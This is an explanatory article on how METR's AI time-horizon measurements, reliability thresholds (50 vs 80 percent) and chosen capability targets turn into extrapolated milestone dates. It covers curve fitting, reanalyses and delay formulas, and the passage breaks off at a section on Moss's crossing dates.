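# How reliability levels and capability targets shift extrapolated AI milestone dates

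## How does a trend in test results become a date?

Many forecasts of advanced AI are extrapolations. A forecaster plots some measure of what AI systems can do against time, extends the trend line until it reaches a level that stands for a milestone, and reads off the date. The milestone might be AI that can do a month of a programmer's work on its own, or AI that can take over the research at an AI company. The date also depends on two choices that the data don't settle. The forecaster has to decide how often the AI must succeed before a task counts as within its reach (half the time, 80 percent, 99 percent), and which level on the scale amounts to the milestone.

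The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled human needs. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the AI will succeed at a given rate, called the reliability level. METR's headline figures use 50 percent, so a model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours has roughly even odds of completing a software task that takes a skilled person two hours.

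### Timing people, then machines

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plain-language post, explains why task length is used to measure ability. AI agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, and the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Task length also helps with comparing models over time. Models outgrow individual tests quickly, so it is hard to find one that can compare a 2019 model with a 2025 one, but task length remains usable as long as somebody keeps building longer tasks.

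Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a person between one minute and thirty hours. One of the shorter ones is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and another is to write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are eight-hour engineering problems in machine learning research.

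METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated how long those would take.

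The AI agents attempted the same tasks, and each agent tried each task about eight times. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step. The researchers converted every score to a pass or a fail, using human performance as the threshold. For each model, they fitted a success curve, which shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

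METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed had no prior context for each task, much like a new hire or a freelancer. Familiarity with a project can make a large difference. On a small set of METR's own coding issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

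The parts of a task must also depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a "month of work" on this scale means a single project rather than a month's worth of small jobs.

### The trend from 2019 to early 2026

OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50 percent horizon of two seconds. Its o3 model, released in April 2025, reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of these two models and the frontier models in between against their release dates, using a logarithmic scale for the horizons so that every doubling takes up the same height. The points lie close to a straight line, whose slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

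The extended trend line reached 167 hours, or one month of full-time work, sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In summary, the paper predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take humans a month, if the results carry over to real software work.

That forecast is now out of date, because the horizon has since grown faster than the seven-month line. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time on the new suite depends on the starting year of the fit. It was 196 days over the whole period since 2019, the same as on the old tasks once METR added the newer models, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

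Some of the apparent speed-up since 2023 came from the change in the task suite. On the old suite, the post-2023 doubling time had been 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. This made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed.

By then the best models were too capable for the test suite to measure well. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) called that guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous version two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who had since joined METR, did not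 take the 12 hours literally. The 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, since the suite had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the tasks in it.

People had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions; the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build much longer tasks. In May, it added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

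### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than any in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

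This is about half the doubling time in the 2025 paper, which was seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, mistakenly attributes a four-month doubling to the original plot. METR's January estimate, based on models since 2023, was close to four months, so the November figure is a modest acceleration compared with that estimate.

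Most human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal notes, so the upper end of the scale depends on researchers' guesses about how long a person would need. The trend describes work that a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment, and METR has too few such tasks to project how fast models will improve on them.

### The formula

Once there is a doubling time, the date is a matter of arithmetic. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it will be the current horizon times 2 to the power *t*/*D*. Set that equal to the target level, the task length that stands for the milestone, and solve for *t*:

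> months to go = doubling time × log₂(target level ÷ current horizon)

The base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings. If the target is eight times the current horizon, log₂(8) = 3, so the wait is three doubling times.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours in early 2026. If the target is 167 hours, the work-month that Kwa and colleagues used, the horizon must grow 13.9 times, which takes 3.8 doublings. At an assumed four months per doubling, that is about 15 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2027. This is an illustration, not a current forecast, because the frontier has advanced since Opus 4.6 and METR has changed the tasks it measures with.

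The reliability level affects the current horizon. The same model has a shorter horizon if it must succeed 80 percent of the time (four to six times shorter for the models in the 2025 paper), so it starts further from the target. The milestone determines the target, and somebody has to decide that it is 167 hours rather than 40 or 2,000. For a given doubling time, the wait depends only on the ratio of the target to the current horizon, so doubling the target or halving the current horizon adds one doubling time, which is four months in the example.

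Because of the logarithm, large errors in level become moderate errors in time. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they argued that, even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, in under a decade AI would still handle many software tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take a little under two years at seven months each, or about 13 months at four months each. A given change of threshold therefore shifts the date less when the trend is faster.

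The "current horizon" can be taken from either the newest model or the fitted line. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, with the 207-day doubling time, the formula puts the work-month 6.5 doublings away, at the end of 2028. That is near the early end of the paper's own range because o3 sat above the long-run line and this calculation treats its lead as permanent. Starting from the line would treat that lead as temporary.

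The current horizon is also the input that METR knows least well. In the example, the work-month is about five months away if the starting point is 66 hours, the top of Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6, and 20 months away if it is 5.3 hours, the bottom. Kwa and colleagues warned of this uncertainty in 2025. Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for an AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon together. This moves the trend line up or down but doesn't change its slope, so they trusted the trend more than any particular model's horizon.

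A reanalysis from late November 2026 supports them. METR treats the human time for each task as if it were known exactly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the uncertainty in these times and included the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in human times as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months in the example. The doubling time itself could also be wrong if METR's stronger human testers tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

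The formula also assumes, without an obvious reason, that every doubling takes the same time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's January estimates put the early GPT-4 models at about three and a half minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at an hour, so part of the rapid growth in between may have happened because longer tasks in this range were barely harder.

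Outside that stretch, Fithian's curve is close to a straight line, which makes extrapolating from 12 hours more defensible. It is harder to say how far the curve stays straight. The test suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, most of them never timed on a human, so it offers little evidence about the curve's shape from there to 167 hours.

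## How is a 50 percent or 80 percent time horizon calculated?

METR calculates the 50 and 80 percent horizons from the same success curve, so a change in the curve's shape moves both, sometimes in opposite directions.

### Fitting the curve

The fit starts from pass-or-fail results. For tasks with a continuous score, Kwa and colleagues chose a passing threshold. On HCAST tasks, it was the target score that the human testers had also aimed for, and on RE-Bench, it was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that falls just short of the threshold gets no credit for that run. An agent that passes six out of eight runs on a task has an observed success rate of 75 percent on it.

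METR then weights the tasks, which come in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. Without weights, an AI that happened to be good at one kind of problem could get credit for it 20 times. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of a quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The weights make little difference. When Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, removed them in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the horizons changed by less than 10 percent.

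The success curve is a logistic function, the standard S-shaped curve for probabilities:

> p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here *p* is the AI's predicted chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each AI. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope, β, sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

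The equation is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

> p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

If β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A task twice as long as the horizon then has odds of one to two, or a 33 percent chance, and a task half as long as the horizon has odds of two to one, or 67 percent. With a lower β, the odds fall more slowly. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the same curve as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which statisticians call log-logistic.

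To choose *h* and β, METR searches for the pair of values that would have made the AI's actual results most probable. This means maximising the following sum over all the tasks, where *w* is a task's weight and *S* is the AI's observed success rate on it:

> sum of w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

Because the sum uses logarithms, results that the curve rates as very unlikely have a large effect on it, and a few surprising failures can outweigh many ordinary results. If the curve gives an AI a 50 percent chance of succeeding on a run and the AI fails, the sum falls by 0.69 before weighting. If the curve gives it a 99.9 percent chance and it fails, the sum falls by 6.9, ten times as much.

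METR calculates error bars for *h* by repeating the fit on resampled data. Each time, it randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. The resulting intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the results depend so much on which tasks are in the suite.

### Reading off a horizon at any success rate

Once METR has *h* and β, the horizon at any other success rate follows from the odds equation. Turning both sides upside down gives 1/p − 1 = (t/h)^β. Solving for *t* gives the general formula:

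> horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 50 percent, 1/p − 1 equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. For 80 percent, 1/p − 1 equals 1/4, so the horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, β. If β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50 percent one. If β is 0.86 it is a fifth, and if β is 0.6 it is a tenth. The table shows the effect for two imaginary AIs that both have a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours.

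| | β = 0.86 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-minute tasks | 99.7% | 98% |
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 97% | 91% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 89% | 82% |
| Success on 12-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 30-hour tasks | 31% | 37% |
| 80 percent horizon | 2 h 24 min | 1 h 11 min |

The AI with the lower slope is worse at tasks shorter than 12 hours and better at longer ones, but a chart of 50 percent horizons would show the two AIs as equal.

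These slopes assume natural logarithms, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, which probably goes with logarithms to base 2. Put straight into the formula, 0.6 would make the 80 percent horizons ten times shorter than the 50 percent ones, yet the 2025 paper found them only about five times shorter. Dividing 0.6 by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693), the conversion that Zhao gives, produces 0.87, and the formula then yields the right factor of five. Without this conversion, a forecaster would underestimate the 80 percent horizon by a factor of two, or one doubling.

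For Claude Opus 4.6, though, the slope was about 0.6 in natural logarithms. Barry's figures imply an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, compared with 12 hours at 50 percent. The gap between the two horizons had grown from fivefold to tenfold in about a year. Much of the gap comes from the way METR fits the curve, but it may also mean that newer models can do much longer tasks without having become proportionately more reliable on tasks of moderate length.

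### Two parameters for the whole curve

The curve has only two parameters, which set its position and steepness, so one end cannot change shape without the other changing too. The curve is also symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio of the 20 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon equals the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon. For Opus 4.6, that implies a 20 percent horizon of about 120 hours. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so that figure comes almost entirely from the AI's results on much shorter tasks.

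Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 paper, wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that the 20 and 80 percent horizons are not fully independent of the 50 percent horizon, and that getting better at the long tasks around its 20 percent horizon can lower an AI's 80 percent horizon.

An AI can have a shorter 80 percent horizon than its predecessor even if it is no worse at any task. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.86, which puts its 80 percent horizon at 48 minutes. Its successor does just as well on short tasks and solves more of the very long ones. The fitted curve has to fall more slowly to match the new successes, so the fit might now give a 50 percent horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.6. The 80 percent horizon would then be 30 minutes, more than a third shorter than before.

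The 50 percent horizon can also differ noticeably from the task length at which an AI actually passes half its tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, shash42 gave the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original results. It passed about 60 percent of the tasks that take a person one to two hours, but its 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours long, which lowered the whole curve. More broadly, shash42 objected that people were drawing large conclusions from 14 samples.

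Failures on very short tasks have the opposite effect on the 50 percent horizon. A logistic curve that falls steeply around 12 hours predicts almost perfect success on a one-minute task, but real models occasionally fail such tasks. Each failure reduces the fit's score heavily, for the reason given above, so the best fit is a flatter curve that predicts a lower success rate on easy tasks. A flatter curve also stays higher on very long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it, so it falls to 80 percent at a shorter task length and to 50 percent at a longer one.

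Barry tested how much this matters by editing the results for Opus 4.6 so that every run on a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The edited results are at least as good as the real ones on every task, yet the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, so the ratio between the two horizons shrank from about ten to about four. If horizons double every four months, the edit would move the extrapolated date for any target nearly four months earlier at 80 percent reliability and almost two months later at 50 percent.

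Among the models METR had measured, only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50 percent horizon in this test. It was closest to the upper end of the suite, where few long tasks constrain the curve. This complicates forecasting because forecasters usually start from the strongest model, whose 50 percent horizon depends most on how it did at trivial tasks.

A more flexible curve would fit the two ends separately. Kwa agreed that a spline, a smooth curve built from several joined pieces, would be better, and gave four reasons why METR hadn't used one. The 80 percent horizon was something of an afterthought, meant as a check on the main result. METR wanted a method that was easy to understand. There were too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. And the analysis already needed about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the error bars, so a slower method would have been a burden. The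 shortage of tasks is the hardest of these problems to get around.

### METR's comparison of other curves

Barry's analysis followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's software. Until 3 March 2026, the software subtracted a penalty equal to the square of the slope from the sum above, then maximised the result. Adding such a penalty is a common technique called regularization, which stops a fit from taking extreme values when data are scarce, but this penalty was strong enough to make every curve somewhat too flat.

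The effect on the 50 percent horizon depended on how capable the AI was. Flattening a curve tilts it around the region where most of the data lie. For a strong AI, most tasks are shorter than its horizon, so the tilt raises the curve at longer tasks and moves the 50 percent crossing toward them. For a weak AI, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so the crossing moves toward shorter tasks. The mistake had therefore made the 50 percent horizons of the newest models too long and those of the oldest too short, which would make the trend look a little steeper than it was. Correcting it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling. The penalty had also lowered the 80 percent horizons of models in general.

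Barry then tried 11 other defensible methods to see how much the results would change. One gave all AIs the same slope. Two capped the predicted success rate at 99.5 percent, which made an occasional failure on an easy task less improbable, and one of these also allowed for repeated runs on the same task tending to have similar results. Two others replaced the logistic function, one with a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100 percent much more slowly, and one with a Weibull curve from survival analysis. Two minimised squared errors, which makes the fit less sensitive to predictions near 0 or 100 percent. The remaining four assumed no formula and smoothed the observed success rates in various ways.

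For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50 percent horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80 percent horizons that differed by a factor of two. Compared with METR's standard fit, most of them brought the two horizons closer together, lowering the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raising the 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. At four months per doubling, the choice of curve can shift an extrapolated date by a little over two months at 50 percent reliability and four months at 80 percent. Most other models varied less than Opus 4.6, and the alternatives generally stayed within METR's published error bars.

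The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve in at least one case. When Barry left out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Barry took the drop as a sign of how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

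To see which curve predicted best, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the AIs' results on the missing family. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest error on both measures, which suggests that giving each AI its own slope adds more noise than information. Several other curves, including METR's standard fit, were close behind.

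If all AIs have the same slope, the ratio between their 50 and 80 percent horizons is also the same, so the two trend lines are parallel by construction. Going from 50 to 80 percent reliability then lowers the trend line without changing its doubling time. METR and others have found it reassuring that the two horizons double at nearly the same rate, but both horizons come from the same two-parameter curves fitted to the same runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate measurements would be.

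The shared slope also makes the growing gap between Opus 4.6's 50 and 80 percent horizons seem less likely to be a property of the model. Barry's figures imply that this fit gives it a 50 percent horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of a little over an hour and a half, a ratio of roughly five, the same as in the 2025 paper.

### Eighty percent of what?

An 80 percent success rate on one-hour tasks could mean that an AI succeeds at each task four times out of five, or that it always succeeds at four-fifths of the tasks and always fails at the rest. According to METR's results page, actual performance falls between these two cases. GPT-5, for example, had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the others.

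Across the whole suite, an AI's runs on a given task all pass or all fail more often than the success curve implies. William Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, looked at each AI's set of runs on each task. If the runs were independent and the curve gave the right odds, about 60 percent of these sets would be all passes or all failures, but 83 percent were. An AI's success depends heavily on which task it gets, and much less on luck from one run to the next. If an AI has failed a task once, its chance of passing on a second attempt is probably lower than the curve indicates.

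These differences between tasks of equal length led to a dispute about METR's 80 percent figures. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss reanalysed the data with a model that gave each task its own difficulty. Moss distinguished two kinds of 80 percent horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an AI has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80 percent chance of completing a random task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter at 80 percent because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it, but the two horizons are equal at 50 percent.

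Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and that METR's 80 percent figures were about ten times too high because they were close to typical horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of less than a minute.

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, since the runs that determine the curve near one hour include every task of about that length, whether easy or hard. Moss accepted that calling METR's horizons typical had been wrong, but doubted that they were marginal either. Barry, who had built a similar model, agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon was the right one to compute, but for recent models got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's were so low because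 the analysis included tasks whose human times were only estimates. Errors in those estimates would look like differences in difficulty and lower the marginal horizon.

Later work by Fithian and Nguyen supports METR's side. One of their statistical models, like Moss's marginal horizon, gives each task its own difficulty and averages over the easy and hard ones. For the strongest AIs, its success curves nearly match those of the simple shared-slope logistic. If the logistic overstated 80 percent horizons tenfold, the two sets of curves should be far apart. Still, for an AI that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80 percent horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's marginal one was five, a difference of three doublings. No choice of curve in Barry's comparison changed the 80 percent figure nearly as much.

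### Is every doubling an equal step?

Because METR's equation measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, raising the time horizon from one minute to two should take the same gain in ability as raising it from eight hours to 16.

Fithian and Nguyen tested this by replacing the logarithm with a spline that could take any shape provided that difficulty never fell as tasks got longer. All 26 AIs shared the same spline, so every AI's results helped determine its shape. This deals with the shortage of tasks that had deterred METR. Barry had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each AI, and they predicted no better than the logistic.

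The shared spline did predict better. The researchers divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their models to four groups at a time, and scored the predictions for the fifth in 12 ways, some of which directly measured the quality of the 50 and 80 percent horizons. The spline models beat the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures, which itself beat METR's standard method on 11. Most of the improvement came from six GPT-4-era AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original error bars.

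Those AIs changed most because their horizons fall between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises with task length. A 15-minute horizon is almost two doublings longer than a four-minute one, but two AIs with those horizons had similar success rates at every task length. So the assumption that every doubling is an equal step doesn't hold in this range, which covers about four of the 17 doublings between METR's shortest and longest tasks.

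The 80 percent horizons of some stronger models are also less certain because they fall in the flat stretch, where difficulty barely changes with task length. For example, a fifth of o3's 110-minute horizon is 22 minutes. In that stretch, a slight change in an AI's measured ability shifts its 80 percent horizon by many minutes.

The trend in METR's chart holds up fairly well. Besides horizons, Fithian and Nguyen's model gives each AI a single ability score based on all its results. Once rescaled to fit METR's chart, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996), and more closely than the new model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. Equal steps on it are close to equal steps in ability, even where the labels in minutes are misleading.

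Other researchers have found the straight-line assumption adequate. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks and found that difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time. Moss saw little curvature in METR's data. Neither finding rules out a local flat stretch, since a line can fit well overall from one second to 30 hours and still miss one in the middle.

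However, a forecast date depends on the labels being right. A forecaster who extends METR's line to 167 hours, or one work-month, assumes that ability will keep growing at the same pace and that each further doubling of task length will add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason to expect the second assumption to hold for tasks longer than the present ones. Steady progress in ability would reach the work-month sooner than the line implies if difficulty levels off again, and later if difficulty rises more steeply. The work-month is 3.8 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, which is almost exactly the width of the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes.

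## How much later is the date if 80 percent success is required?

When an AI's 50 percent horizon reaches the target length, the AI has even odds of completing a task that long. Requiring 80 percent reliability moves the date back to when the odds reach four to one. The easiest way to calculate this delay is to hold the task fixed and let the AI improve.

### The delay formula

On the success curve, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, so each time the 50 percent horizon, *h*, doubles, the odds on a task of fixed length, *t*, grow by a factor of 2^β. With a slope (β) of 0.86, that factor is about 1.8. The odds rise from 1 to 1.8 after one doubling, 3.3 after two and 6 after three, passing 4 after about 2.3 doublings. In general, the odds reach four to one after *n* doublings, where 2^(βn) = 4, so *n* is 2/β:

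> delay = doubling time × 2/β

A forecaster who knows both horizons doesn't need the slope, because 2/β is also the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them:

> delay = doubling time × log₂(50 percent horizon ÷ 80 percent horizon)

Neither version includes the target, so if the slope and the doubling time stay constant, requiring 80 percent success delays the date by the same number of months whether the target is a work-week or a work-year.

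| 50 percent horizon ÷ 80 percent horizon | Slope (β) | Extra doublings | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 5 | 0.86 | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 0.60 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |

METR's long-run doubling time since 2019 is roughly seven months, and Faisal gave a figure of 3.6 months for recent models around the time of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. The doubling time matters about as much as the ratio. A tenfold ratio with a 3.6-month doubling time delays the date about as much as a threefold ratio with a seven-month doubling time.

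In the running example, requiring 80 percent success delays the date by a little over 13 months. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. At four months per doubling, the 50 percent horizon reaches the 167-hour work-month after 3.8 doublings, or 15 months, in the spring of 2027. The 80 percent horizon reaches it after 7.2 doublings, or about 29 months, in mid-2028.

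The curve that gives every AI the same slope puts the 50 percent horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes and the 80 percent horizon at just over an hour and a half. The 50 percent date is then 17 months away and the 80 percent date 27 months away, a delay of under ten months. Switching to this curve moves the 50 percent date about two months later and the 80 percent date about two months earlier.

Errors that change both horizons by the same percentage don't affect the delay. For example, ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If that applied equally at both reliability levels, both dates in the example would move earlier by the same amount, about two months or a little less.

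### Do the two horizons double at the same rate?

The formula treats the stricter requirement as a level shift, which multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If the 80 percent horizon grows more slowly than the 50 percent horizon, the ratio between them keeps growing and the delay is longer for more distant targets. The extra delay is the difference between the two doubling times multiplied by the number of doublings the 80 percent horizon still needs. If the 80 percent horizon in the running example doubled every 4.5 months instead of every four, the delay would grow by 3.5 months for a work-month target and by more than five months for a work-year target.

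METR's results page, which has measurements up to May 2026, describes the trends in the 50 and 80 percent horizons as "very similar". But between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 a year later, the 50 percent horizon grew faster. It rose from 59 minutes to 12 hours, doubling about every three months, while the 80 percent horizon rose from 15 minutes to 70, doubling about every five months. If both rates continued, the 50 percent horizon would reach a work-month within about a year of Opus 4.6, and the 80 percent horizon only after three years.

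There are good reasons not to extrapolate from those two models. Much of the apparent divergence disappears with the shared-slope curve, which puts the ratio for Opus 4.6 back at about five. The older figures also come from a smaller task suite and from software that still contained the penalty on steep curves. According to Barry's note comparing curves (METR, 2026), that mistake affected the 80 percent horizons of earlier models more than those of recent ones. Since it generally made 80 percent horizons too short, correcting it should make their growth look somewhat slower, so some of the difference remains.

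Fithian and Nguyen's spline models give another reason to think the delay is more stable than the dates. In the simpler of their two models, the chance of success depends on the AI's ability and the difficulty of tasks of a given length. Difficulty is constant for a fixed target, so the time it takes to go from 50 to 80 percent success depends only on how quickly ability grows. If work-month tasks are much harder for AIs than METR's trend line implies, both dates will be later, but the gap between them need not change.

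*BRIDGE* combines AI results on METR's 170 original tasks with results on four other benchmarks, which cover software bugs, machine learning competitions, office work and cybersecurity. It estimates how difficult each task is for AIs, then uses METR's human times to convert difficulty into task length. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. With this method, *BRIDGE* can estimate horizons for AIs that METR's data didn't cover.

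The paper reports a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 40 minutes for the best models of late 2025, a ratio of three. The 50 percent horizon doubled about every six months. The paper is inconsistent about the 80 percent horizon's doubling time, giving about six months in the text and about seven in a figure caption. Starting from 40 minutes, the 80 percent horizon needs eight doublings to reach a work-month. It would get there nine or ten months after the 50 percent horizon if both double every six months, but about 17 months after if the 80 percent horizon doubles every seven.

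*BRIDGE* calculated the two horizons in different ways, so even matching doubling times would be weak evidence of a constant gap. The 50 percent horizon follows directly from an AI's ability score, but the 80 percent horizon also depends on how sharply tasks separate strong AIs from weak ones, which varies a lot. The researchers therefore averaged the predicted success rates over groups of 15 tasks and found the task length at which the average crossed 80 percent. The resulting 80 percent horizons ranged from 20 minutes on the office tasks to 1.1 hours on the machine learning competitions.

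The ratio of three may also be too low. *BRIDGE* counted an AI as successful on a METR task if it passed at least half of its runs. An AI that passes a task five times out of eight gets the same credit as one that always passes it, so the data used in the analysis already omit some of the unreliability that an 80 percent requirement is meant to capture.

### Models that change places

When a forecast starts from the best model, the choice of model can depend on the reliability level. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short posts on LessWrong, listed METR's figures when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 led at 50 percent with a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At 80 percent, o3 and Claude 4 Opus shared the lead with 20 minutes, ahead of Grok 4. Starting from Grok 4 instead of o3 would therefore make the 50 percent date earlier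 and the 80 percent date later.

The lead at 50 percent was only about a quarter of a doubling and may not have been real. Kwa and colleagues estimate o3's horizon at 110 minutes, the same as Grok 4's.

Comparing two models also gives a poor estimate of growth. GPT-5 came out a little under four months after o3, with a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. The figures in tdo's list imply a doubling time of six and a half months for the 50 percent horizon between the two models. The 80 percent horizon grew from 20 to 25 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 11 or 12 months. If GPT-5 had reached 30 minutes, that doubling time would have been about six months.

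In *BRIDGE*, o3's 80 percent horizon is shorter than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The paper suggests that o3's extended reasoning may help more with tasks at the edge of a model's ability than with doing easier tasks reliably. METR's results make that doubtful, since o3 tied for the longest 80 percent horizon on METR's own tasks. *BRIDGE* had no o3 results on those tasks and scored it on the other four benchmarks, while its data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came mainly from METR's suite and the software bugs. This difference in tasks may explain why o3 ranks below Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *BRIDGE*.

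### Moss's crossing dates

Jonas Moss's February 2026 reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives dates for both reliability levels. METR fits the success curves first and then the trend line, but Moss fitted them together, using a Bayesian version of a model used to score exams. In his version, tasks differ both in difficulty and in how well they separate strong AIs from weak ones.

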